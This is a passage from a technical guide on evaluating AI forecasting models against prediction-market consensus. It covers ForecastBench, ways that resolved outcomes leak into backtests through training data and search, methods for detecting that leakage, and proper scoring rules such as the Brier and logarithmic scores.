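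The average of the models' forecasts scored 0.266, which was 2.72 times the closing price's 0.098. But traders at closing often had months of news that the models lacked, so Douven also compared each model with the last market price on or before its training cutoff. Each model's score was still 1.61 to 2.64 times the market's, with a mean ratio of 1.95.

| Training cutoff | Models | Questions already resolved | Market's score at cutoff | Models' scores | Ratio |
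|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | 4 | 0 | 0.221–0.232 | 0.362–0.413 | 1.63–1.80 |
| September 2024 | 4 | 27 | 0.204 | 0.328–0.389 | 1.61–1.91 |
| November 2024 | 1 | 44 | 0.165 | 0.361 | 2.19 |
| January 2025 | 3 | 91–92 | 0.142–0.143 | 0.286–0.377 | 2.01–2.64 |
| July to August 2025 | 3 | 153–156 | 0.125–0.133 | 0.273–0.311 | 2.06–2.48 |

The September 2024 row shows why the date matters. A forecaster who copied the market exactly on that date would have scored 0.204, about twice the closing price's score, so a comparison with closing prices would have made the forecaster look worse than the market it copied.

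The matching is imperfect for the newest and the oldest models. For the newest models, about three-quarters of the questions had resolved before the cutoff, so the last price before the cutoff was the closing price. These models' ratios therefore mostly compare closing prices with a model's memory of past events. Douven points out that any outcomes the models had seen in training would tend to help them, and they still did worse than the markets. For the four oldest models, about a quarter of the markets had no bets before the cutoff, so Douven used the opening price, which is 50 percent unless the market's creator changes it. Some of those markets opened after the cutoff. Leaving out the doubtful cases changed the range of ratios to 1.40–2.68 and the mean to 1.94.

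Both problems affect the September 2024 models less, so their ratios of 1.61 to 1.91 are probably the fairest. Even so, all 15 models did worse than if they had always answered 50 percent. The study tested quick answers from memory, and systems that search and reason at length may do much better.

Outcomes need accurate dates as well. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets expert, crowd and AI forecasts side by side, with a warning that their dates and coverage differ. For each resolution, it uses the date Metaculus recorded it, which can be later than the event. If a court rules on 3 March and Metaculus resolves the question on 20 March, a model with information up to 10 March may already have the answer.

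### How ForecastBench does it

ForecastBench routinely records a consensus. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes a new round of 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND site, such as whether US health authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before January 2026. The other 250 are dataset questions, which software generates by filling in templates from data series such as conflict records, economic statistics and share prices. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a coming 30-day period than its recent average.

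In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the organisers prefer market questions with active trading. They draw equally from each source and aim for an even spread of topics within it.

The organisers build each question set about ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people. When they build the set, they record the market price of each market question, called the *freeze value*. For dataset questions, which make up half the set, they record the current value of the series, such as an inflation rate. These questions have no market price on record, so they cannot be used to test whether a model is following the market.

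Prices become more accurate during the ten days. Over 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus calculated a Brier score of 0.0843 for the freeze value and 0.0767 for the price on the due date. A model should be compared with the freeze value if it saw only that price, and with the due-date price if it could look that up.

ForecastBench has separate leaderboards for models with and without the freeze value. The Baseline board is for models without tools, whose prompts contain no market forecasts. Entrants on the Tournament board receive the freeze value and can use any tool or method. Bastani and colleagues expect the distinction between the boards to become less clear as models start to search for market prices unprompted, and the organisers told Dominus that they plan to retire the Baseline board.

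The original design also scored market questions provisionally before they resolved, by comparing each forecast with the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day. Karger and colleagues reasoned that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. But these provisional scores reward agreement with later opinion, so an evaluator who wants to separate truth from consensus should count only resolved questions.

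### Questions that the market has nearly settled

About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, according to Dominus. Such questions are a weak test of whether a forecaster can improve on the market. If events priced at *p* happen with probability *p*, the market's average Brier score on them is *p*(1 − *p*). A forecaster who knew every outcome would score 0, so *p*(1 − *p*) is the largest possible average improvement. It is 0.25 at a price of 0.5, 0.0475 at 0.95 and 0.0099 at 0.99.

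Results on these questions are also erratic. Suppose the market puts an event at 97 percent and a model puts it at 90. If the event happens, the model's score is 0.0091 worse than the market's. If it doesn't, the model's score is 0.1309 better, enough to cancel 14 of those small losses. Over a few dozen questions, the comparison depends on whether one or two surprises occur. Still, a confident consensus that turns out to be wrong is the error an evaluator would most like a model to catch. An evaluator with a large question set should therefore include some near-certain questions and report their results separately.

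Recording the price earlier means that fewer questions are nearly settled at that point. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that prices three days after a market opened clustered around 50 percent, while prices three days before resolution clustered near 0 and 100. An evaluator should set the recording date by counting forward from the opening, because nobody knows in advance when a question that can end early will end.

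### The dispute over ForecastBench's questions and human baseline

Good Judgment has criticised ForecastBench in several posts. It sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the matter, but some of its objections are sound.

One set of objections concerns the questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that dataset questions suit language models because data are plentiful and base rates are clear, and that developers can now train for the published sources. It adds that resolved questions tend to have short horizons and that every question is yes-or-no. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that decision-makers did not choose the topics.

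The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that models may have an advantage on dataset questions and considers market questions a better test of human-like forecasting in some ways. In July 2026 it promised to update the dataset questions that autumn and to add questions that ask for quantiles instead of a yes-or-no probability. The disguised questions are less of a problem for telling evidence from opinion, because traders can be wrong about the warmest July and their price is on record.

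Good Judgment also objects to the human baseline. The superforecasters took part once, in July 2024, and models now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment says that the superforecasters had little time to answer many questions and did not work in teams. It also says that an average of about eight forecasters answered each question, while even its basic commissions use 16 or more.

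The complaint about teams is only partly right. Karger and colleagues report that the 39 superforecasters worked alone for about half of a nine-day exercise, after which they could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question. This allowed some teamwork, though less than is usual at Good Judgment. The institute accepts the complaint about the baseline's age. It says its extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and it announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

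Metaculus avoids this problem by recruiting professional forecasters for each tournament. Wilson reports that the professionals' lead over the best bots fell from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026, before the near-tie that summer. Good Judgment's remark in July that the professionals had won every tournament "by a large margin" no longer describes the results. The best bots are close to parity with a current human baseline too, at least on Metaculus's short-term questions.

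The superforecasters' median is also not independent of the market. Dominus found that the superforecasters' question set included the freeze value for all 90 market questions. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." An evaluator who compares a model with the market price recorded for the same question does not need the 2024 baseline.

### Choosing questions before the answers are known

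An evaluator should choose questions on which the model and the consensus are likely to disagree, since only those can distinguish the model from one that copies the consensus. Good candidates include questions where the market price is between 20 and 80 percent, where the market and the experts are far apart, or where important evidence has appeared since the last survey. A trial run with other models can also identify questions on which they disagree with the market. Scores on a set chosen this way apply to contested questions and will understate how often the model is right in general.

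The choice of questions must not depend on whether the consensus proved wrong, because someone who always contradicted the consensus would get everything right on a set made up only of its errors.

Hindsight can also enter through the choice of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. An evaluator who keeps only resolved questions gives away the same clue whenever a yes can come early but a no has to wait for the deadline. To avoid this, the evaluator can either include only questions whose deadlines have passed, however early they resolved, or list open questions now and wait for all of them to resolve. Requiring a minimum number of traders can also bring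 in hindsight if the evaluator counts them at closing, since surprising news may attract traders. Counting them on the day the price is recorded is safer.

Before any answers arrive, the evaluator should publish a dated list of the questions and their resolution rules. It should also state the main measure of consensus and when it will be recorded, the scoring rule, how missing answers will be handled, and which comparison will count as the result. Otherwise, someone who tries enough comparisons will find a favourable one. When Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market, two looked better, about as many as would be expected by chance alone. Dominus examined those two separately because other people had named them before the analysis.

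The questions should also cover many topics and periods. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* describes the 299 questions of an earlier benchmark, all from early 2025, as easy and correlated. Its replacement uses 1,417 questions. If a model's advantage over the market has a correlation of 0.05 between any two questions, then by the formula for the effective number of opinions, 299 questions are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and 1,417 to about 20. Covering unrelated subjects and different months helps more than adding questions, because it lowers the correlation. The replacement's questions all date from October 2025 and resolved that December, so a single unexpected event could affect many of them. Forecasters on ForecastBench submit up to eight forecasts on each dataset question, at horizons from a week to ten years, and an evaluator should not count these as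 eight separate questions.

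## Keeping the answers out of the model's reach

Even a well-chosen question is useless if the model has already read the outcome. An evaluator can guard against this with a live test or a backtest. In a *live test*, the evaluator records the model's forecast before the event and waits for the answer. In a *backtest*, the evaluator picks a forecast date in the past, asks about events that happened after both that date and the model's training cutoff, and lets the model search only material published by the forecast date. *Leakage* is any route by which information from after the forecast date reaches the model.

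In a live test the outcome cannot leak, because nobody knows it yet. The main drawback is that an answer may take months, and developers may have replaced the model by then. Models tested in different months also answer different questions, which makes their scores hard to compare, as Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. A backtest gives a score the same day and can use the same questions for every model, provided those questions all resolved after the latest training cutoff among the models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that few such questions exist for the newest models, and that most have short horizons.

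### Outcomes learned in training

Memory of past events can change which model looks best. In Douven's study, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8 percent higher (worse) than that of ten larger commercial models. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the gap was 8.9 percent. On those questions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the small LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

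Developers publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, and a stated cutoff does not guarantee that the model has no information about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that it knew of no meeting. When its instructions stated a cutoff of November 2023, it correctly gave the date as 15 November. This suggests that the model had information from after its stated cutoff but doesn't prove it, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

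A stated cutoff may also cover only the first stage of training, while the human ratings used later contain newer information. The hidden instructions that developers put before a user's message can also include newer information. In Anthropic's Claude app, these instructions reportedly mentioned the presidential inauguration of January 2025, though the model's cutoff was November 2024. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer does not change the model or its instructions afterwards.

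Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Without that instruction, the models did much better on questions whose outcomes were in their training data than on questions that resolved later. The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap. Difficulty alone does not explain the gap. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered the period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose training did not, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

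### Search results from the future

Search engines let users ask for pages from before a given date, and many backtests have relied on this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date limits of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They used a language model to grade roughly 100 pages per question. For 71 percent of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the limit, and for 41 percent it returned a page that revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81 and 55 percent.

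They describe four ways this happens:

- Publishers update old pages. A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, listed launches up to 2023.
- New material appears beside old text. An article from 2016 carried a link to a report of a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- The date on a page can be wrong. One page that was supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
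- An omission can reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered a question about a war by 2024.

Pages that were written before the cutoff date can still leak later information through their ranking, because today's search engine ranks them. Filtering the text of the pages would not catch this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that a search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. A search for "jan 6", limited to the years before 2020, returned pages about American politics.

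El Lahib and colleagues also measured how leakage affected forecasts, using 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. Almost all of the apparent benefit of research therefore came from leakage. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, because these 93 were chosen for having a serious leak.

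### Questions that give away their answers

Real questions can give away their answers, as the time traveller's question about alien life did. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so an evaluator in 2025 could have included the question in a backtest. But a model with access to the backtest's date could rule out a yes, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026.

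*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* checked earlier benchmarks for this flaw and found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10 percent in one by Tao and colleagues, gave away their answers.

Questions written from later news reports have a related flaw, because news mostly covers things that happened. One question in a benchmark by Dai and colleagues was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question's existence suggests that the answer is yes. A small classifier from 2021, with no access to news, answered over 80 percent of that benchmark's yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would get 50 percent. It got only 55 percent right on questions from Metaculus and 59 percent on questions from Manifold.

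### Auditing a backtest by hand

A careful backtest can reduce leakage from search a great deal. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater and an audit of its searches. Some leaks came from live displays on web pages. For example, a search about a company's shares, limited to July 2024, returned the July 2025 price. Other leaks came from Wikipedia, where the current version of a chess player's page gave results from after the date limit.

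The team had a language model flag search results that seemed to contain later information, and then checked 502 search traces by hand:

| | Leaked | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 412 |

About 20 percent of the model's flags were correct, and it caught 64 percent of the leaks. It flagged 236 of the 4,411 results in the full set. Alur and colleagues used those two rates to estimate that the full set contained 47 flagged leaks and 26 missed ones, together about 1.65 percent of all results.

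That estimate is probably too low. Flagged traces made up 16 percent of the hand-checked sample but only 5 percent of the full set, so the sample overstates the share of leaks the model caught. Nine of the 421 unflagged traces in the sample leaked. At that rate, the 4,175 unflagged results would contain about 89 leaks, and the overall leak rate would be about 3 percent.

The leaks seem to have had little effect on accuracy. The system's Brier score rose from 0.1159 to 0.1161 when the team removed every flagged response, and to 0.1166 when they replaced the forecast with 50 percent on every question that had five or more flags. These checks do not cover leaks that the model missed, but a small live test was also reassuring. On 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.1002 and the market 0.1111, a difference too small to be statistically significant on so few questions.

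An audit of one model does not show whether another model's searches leak. When the team ran gpt-oss-120b in the same system, it scored higher on a set of market questions than any other model they tried. But 17 percent of its searches had leaked, affecting 57 percent of the questions.

### Rebuilding the web as it was

Newer backtests try to give a model the web as it stood on the forecast date. Wang and colleagues set that date at 1 July 2026 and drew on an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before then, together with old versions of Wikipedia articles. Their search tool ranks these pages using only the archive, so later events cannot affect the order.

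The second source is the live web. The system fetches each page, rejects prediction-market sites, and passes the rest to a language model that checks whether all the text was public before the forecast date. This model is not shown the question or the answer. If it finds later information or cannot determine the date, the system withholds the whole page. The system withheld 16 percent of about 300,000 pages. The team reviewed 3,087 pages again with more computation and found only 14 that had passed the first review but disclosed later information.

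Withholding the answer from the reviewer matters for telling truth from consensus. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) also filters the live web, but it gives its filter the outcome. Wang and colleagues report that the filter blocked a legitimate forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the result. Such a filter removes opinions that turned out to be right, so the model gets a less accurate consensus than people saw at the time.

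*ForecastGym* (2026) combines the two designs. It saves what each search provider returns for a question on several dates and adds the outcome only after the question resolves. Evaluators can then give different models the same saved evidence. This prevents leaks through search, but a newer model may still have learned the outcome in training.

### Measuring leakage from the scores

A common check for leakage in training is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that the simple version of this check is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier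 scale relative to the crowd. Models know more about the months just after their cutoff than about later ones, and this legitimate advantage produces the same kind of gap in scores as leakage would.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that adding more questions cannot solve the problem. Suppose a model scores 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. It might have scored 0.10 without leakage because it knew more about the earlier period, or leaked outcomes might have improved its score from 0.20 to 0.10. The scores are the same in both cases. Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not rule out leakage either. The evaluator needs outside information, and Zhang and Stadie propose two sources of it.

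The first is a reliably known cutoff. Honest knowledge should fade gradually as questions move past the cutoff, while memorised outcomes stop there. The evaluator therefore:

1. sorts the questions by how long before or after the cutoff they resolved;
2. subtracts the crowd's Brier score from the model's on each question, to allow for difficulty;
3. compares questions within about 90 days on either side of the cutoff;
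4. repeats the comparison at dates that are not the cutoff, where no jump should appear.

If a model's scores suddenly get worse at its true cutoff, that is evidence of leakage near that date. It does not show how much leakage inflated the scores on older questions.

The second source is a control model that has not seen the outcomes of any of the questions, and whose accuracy changes over time as the tested model's would without leakage. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.14 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control's worsens from 0.19 to 0.21 on the same questions. The control's change of 0.02 is the effect of time. The remaining 0.04 of the tested model's 0.06 change is the estimated leakage, so its adjusted score for the earlier period is 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. If the control is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, this method overestimates the leakage.

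Even partial memory can inflate a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie model a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

The leak then removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the honest Brier score. If a model's honest forecast is 40 percent for an event that happens, its Brier score is 0.36. A leak with *w* = 0.5 moves the forecast to 70 percent and the score to 0.09, a reduction of 75 percent. The score improves most where the honest forecast was badly wrong, so leakage can look like an ability to spot errors in the consensus.

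To test their methods, they trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes of certain questions. That copy gained nothing on questions with no such documents and gained 0.063 on questions with 64 documents each. The cutoff method detected the leak, but its estimate of 0.052 was about twice the true average gain of 0.024. One reason was that most of the outcomes were "no", so the copy had learned to favor "no" and did worse on later questions.

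Among current models, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its cutoff in a comparison with forecasts that related models had made live. A comparison with unrelated models gave a smaller jump that was not significant. Five other models showed no significant leakage after adjustment with a control model, though the tests could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.05 to 0.10.

### Checking the date of each claim

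Another method examines the reasons a model gives. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split the model's written rationale into separate factual claims and search for the earliest date on which each could have been known. They then rerun the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate how much each one affects the prediction. A claim's weight is the average change it makes across all the orders in which the claims could be added, a quantity known as its Shapley value. The final measure is:

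leakage rate = total weight of leaked claims / total weight of all claims

A claim's weight does not depend on whether the claim pushes the forecast up or down. If three claims have weights of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the second is leaked, the rate is 30 percent.

The team also built TimeSPEC, a system that uses these checks to prevent leakage. It drafts a forecast, removes claims that fail the date check, searches for replacements, and writes a final forecast using only claims that pass. On questions that the models might have seen in training, ordinary date-limited search had leakage rates of 4.7 to 13.1 percent. TimeSPEC reduced them to between 0.8 and 1.8 percent and worsened the Brier score by at most 0.015.

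Removing leaks lowered scores more on tasks where the outcome was hard to foresee. In one task, the model had to rank shares in December 2019 by their returns over the next six months, a period that included the start of the pandemic. A score of 0.5 means no correlation with the true ranking. With date-limited search the model scored 0.724, and 73 percent of the weight came from leaked claims. With TimeSPEC it scored 0.613. In predicting Supreme Court decisions, where precedent is a good guide, the score fell only from 0.835 to 0.818.

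A dated rationale can expose a leak but cannot rule one out, because a model can use what it remembers without mentioning it. Li and colleagues found no reference to later events in 98.8 percent of the rationales from models trained to reason at length. Yet those models still did better on questions whose outcomes they had seen, and by a larger margin than the other models did. TimeSPEC has the same limitation, because the model that writes the final forecast still has its memory.

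### When people's forecasts reach the model

All these precautions are meant to keep out the outcome, but people's opinions about it can still get in. A forecast published before the forecast date is not strictly leakage, since anyone could have used it, but a model can match human accuracy by copying it.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a Manifold question on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023, so a model could have absorbed their view in training or found it by searching. A live test does not prevent this, because the current price is online when the model forecasts.

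A model that knows the market price can also appear to be good at research. Alur and colleagues tested their system on ForecastBench's market questions with and without the price. With neither search nor the price, it had a Brier score of 0.116. Searching improved the score to 0.085. Being told the price without searching improved it to 0.103, about 42 percent of the gain from searching. If a model finds the price by searching, an evaluator could easily credit the improvement to its reading of the evidence.

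Both Alur and colleagues and Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites for this reason. A model then cannot look up the price directly, but it can still find prices quoted in news articles and predictions that experts publish elsewhere. With the sites blocked, the best systems that Wang and colleagues tested still matched the market's accuracy on 54 questions linked to Polymarket. These systems evidently did not need the price from a market site, but they may still have relied on opinion. One recurring error the team found was following a public consensus that proved wrong.

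*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* addresses this by measuring the model's *edge*, which is how much it improves on the crowd (a later section explains the calculation). The evaluator can then show every model the market price, because a model that copies the price has an edge of zero, however accurate the price is. Human traders can also see the price, and they profit only by improving on it.

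Leakage can still distort a model's measured edge over the market. Suppose the market price of an event was 40 percent on the forecast date and 80 percent a week later, and the event then happened. A model that found the later price through a leaky search and copied it would appear to have made a better forecast than the market price on the forecast date.

### A procedure for evaluators

1. Leave a buffer after the cutoff. Use questions that resolved at least a few months after the latest stated cutoff of any model in the test or, if enough questions remain, after the latest release date.
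2. Give the models a dated archive to search, and rank its pages without using later information. Block market sites or give every model the price from the forecast date. Check a random sample of each model's search results by hand, including results that an automatic filter has passed.
3. Run the same models and tools on a smaller set of live questions. If a model's edge over the market is much larger in the backtest than in the live test, suspect leakage, though a small live set may differ by chance or contain harder questions.
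4. Compare scores before and after each model's cutoff, using some older questions kept for this purpose. Look for a jump at the cutoff, or compare the change with that of a well-matched control model. Publish the unadjusted score beside any adjusted one, with the size of the smallest leak that the test could have detected.

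## Scoring probabilities against outcomes

Once the questions resolve, the evaluator can score the model's forecasts with a *scoring rule*, which turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Under a badly chosen rule, a forecaster can get a better score by stating a probability it does not believe, and the scores then reveal little about its judgment.

Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that weather forecasters often had to choose between ignoring the scoring system and "playing the system", which could mean forecasting something other than what they expected. He wanted a score that would not influence forecasters in any undesirable way, and proposed what is now called the Brier score. His version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, most people now count only one of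 the two errors, which gives the 0 to 1 scale used in the previous sections.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really holds. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Good also proposed the logarithmic score, which is the main alternative to Brier's. With *m* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome (1 or 0), the two scores are:

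Brier score = (*m* − *y*)²

logarithmic score = −ln *m* if the event happens, −ln(1 − *m*) if it does not

Both are penalties, as in most recent work according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), although Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards.

The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives 99 percent to an event that does not happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. At 99.9 percent, the Brier score barely changes, while the logarithmic score rises to 6.9. At 100 percent, the Brier score reaches its maximum of 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite, so one such mistake makes the forecaster's average logarithmic score infinite.

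### Why the Brier score is proper

Suppose an event has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *m*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − *m*)². Otherwise the score is *m*². The expected score is therefore:

*p*(1 − *m*)² + (1 − *p*)*m*² = *p* − 2*pm* + *m*² = (*m* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster has no control over *p*(1 − *p*). The other term, (*m* − *p*)², is zero when *m* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If *p* is 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 1 raises it to 0.30, and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

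The proof holds for two meanings of *p*. If *p* is the forecaster's own belief, the proof shows that reporting that belief honestly gives the best expected score. This matters when developers train a model on its scores, because training favours reports that score well. If *p* is how often such events happen given the available evidence, the proof shows that forecasts closer to that frequency score better on average. An evaluator needs only this second result, which holds whether or not the model is trying to score well.

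A result that Leonard Savage published in 1971, and that Gneiting and Raftery made rigorous, explains where other proper scores come from. The graph of *p*(1 − *p*), the lowest expected Brier score for each true probability *p*, is an arch. Reporting *m* corresponds to the tangent to the arch at *m*, and the expected score is the height of that tangent at *p*. The tangent lies above the arch everywhere except at *m*, so any report other than *p* gives a higher, and therefore worse, expected score. Any other curve that bends the same way throughout also gives a strictly proper score. The logarithmic score comes from the curve −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

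Reporting 99 percent when the right probability is 90 percent adds 0.0081 to the average penalty under the Brier score, and so does reporting 90 percent when the right probability is 99. Under the logarithmic score, the overconfident report adds 0.144 and the underconfident one adds 0.071. As Gneiting and Raftery recount, Savage showed that if a proper score for yes-or-no events always penalises two such opposite mistakes equally, the added penalty must be proportional to the squared gap between the reported probability and the right one.

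### Calibration, separation and uncertainty

An average score combines several things that an evaluator may want to know separately. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided the Brier score into three parts. To calculate them, group the questions by the probability that the forecaster stated, and find how often the event happened in each group:

- *calibration error* is the average squared difference between a group's stated probability and its actual frequency;
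- *separation* is the average squared difference between a group's frequency and the overall frequency;
- *uncertainty* is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself.

Larger groups count for more in the two averages. The parts then combine exactly:

Brier score = calibration error − separation + uncertainty

Separation, which Murphy called "resolution", measures how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. This use of the word is unrelated to the resolution of a question.

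Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation that replaces each stated probability with the actual frequency in its group. The resulting improvement in the score is the calibration error. The uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who states the overall frequency every time. The separation is the improvement of the corrected forecasts over that score.

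The groups must not be too small. If every forecast is a different number, each group contains one question and its "frequency" is just that question's outcome. Any forecaster then gets a perfect score for separation. Evaluators usually avoid this by pooling similar forecasts, although the three parts may then not add up exactly.

### A copier and a better-informed model

Suppose a consensus gives each of 200 events a 90 percent chance, and 180 of them happen. A better-informed model gives half of the events a 99 percent chance and the other half an 81 percent chance. In the first half, 99 events happen, and in the second, 81 happen.

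| | Copier of the consensus | Better-informed model |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Separation | 0 | 0.0081 |
| Uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.0819 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.325 | 0.271 |
| Share of outcomes called correctly | 90% | 90% |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so a calibration test cannot distinguish them. Counting correct calls doesn't help either, because both gave every event a probability above 50 percent. The model does better than the copier on both proper scores, but only slightly better on the Brier score. Always answering 50 percent would give a Brier score of 0.25, and the copier achieves most of the model's improvement over that baseline.

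You can't identify a copier by its separation either. If half the questions are reworded so that "yes" becomes "no", the consensus gives 90 percent on 100 questions and 10 percent on the rest. The copier's Brier score is still 0.09, but its separation is 0.16, all of which comes from the consensus. The model's separation is 0.1681, so its advantage is still 0.0081.

An evaluator needs a proper score, because any other kind can penalise a model for stating the right probability. But a proper score depends only on the stated probability and the outcome, so it cannot show how the model arrived at that probability. A forecaster who reaches 99 percent by studying the evidence gets the same score as one who finds that figure in a well-informed newsletter. To learn whether the model adds anything to the consensus, the evaluator must also score the consensus on the same questions.

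The squared-gap result implies that when the consensus matches the evidence, departing from it adds the square of the departure to a model's expected penalty. If the consensus is 90 percent but the evidence supports only 70 percent, copying the consensus adds 0.04.

### Information that a poor score can hide

A model's forecasts can contain more information than the consensus and still score worse. Suppose the better-informed model's forecasts are too cautious, giving 70 percent where they should give 99 and 60 percent where they should give 81. Its separation is still 0.0081, but its calibration error is 0.0641 and its Brier score is 0.146, much worse than the copier's 0.09. An evaluator who learned the pattern from earlier questions could translate 70 into 99 and 60 into 81, and recover the score of 0.0819. Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can repair calibration but cannot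 add separation. Brier had earlier seen a milder case in a series of 85 rain forecasts, where the stated probabilities were related to how often it rained but the forecaster needed to adjust the scale.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) defines one forecaster as at least as well informed as another if adding random noise to its forecasts could give them the same statistical relation to the outcomes as the other's forecasts. In the example, the model is better informed than the consensus because its forecasts can all be replaced with 90 percent, but they can't be recovered from a constant 90 percent, which doesn't show which events are safer. Bröcker proves that the better-informed forecaster has at least as much separation under every strictly proper score, so this part of the result does not depend on choosing Brier's.

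Real models can have little separation. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, with no search and no context beyond the question. On questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, a constant forecast of the overall frequency would have scored 0.216. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while the smaller Qwen model scored 0.234, worse than the constant forecast. For Claude Opus, the calibration error was 0.012, the separation 0.034 and the uncertainty 0.215, so perfect recalibration would have improved its score only from 0.193 to 0.181. These models are no longer the newest, and they answered without research. The study did not record market prices, so it cannot show whether their separation came from evidence or from opinions in their training text.

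### When accuracy and calibration mislead

Accuracy is the share of outcomes that a forecaster calls correctly, so all probabilities above 50 percent count the same. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly proper, because forecasters can't expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs, but they can often expect an equal one. A forecaster who believes 55 percent can say 99 without changing the score, and one who has good reason to move from 90 to 60 scores the same after moving. Accuracy can therefore fail to identify a model that is rightly less confident than the consensus but still favors the same outcome.

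Some other natural measures, such as the linear score, are not proper. The linear score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Claiming certainty that the event will happen would raise the expected score to 0.70. Average absolute error has the same fault, since it equals one minus the average linear score.

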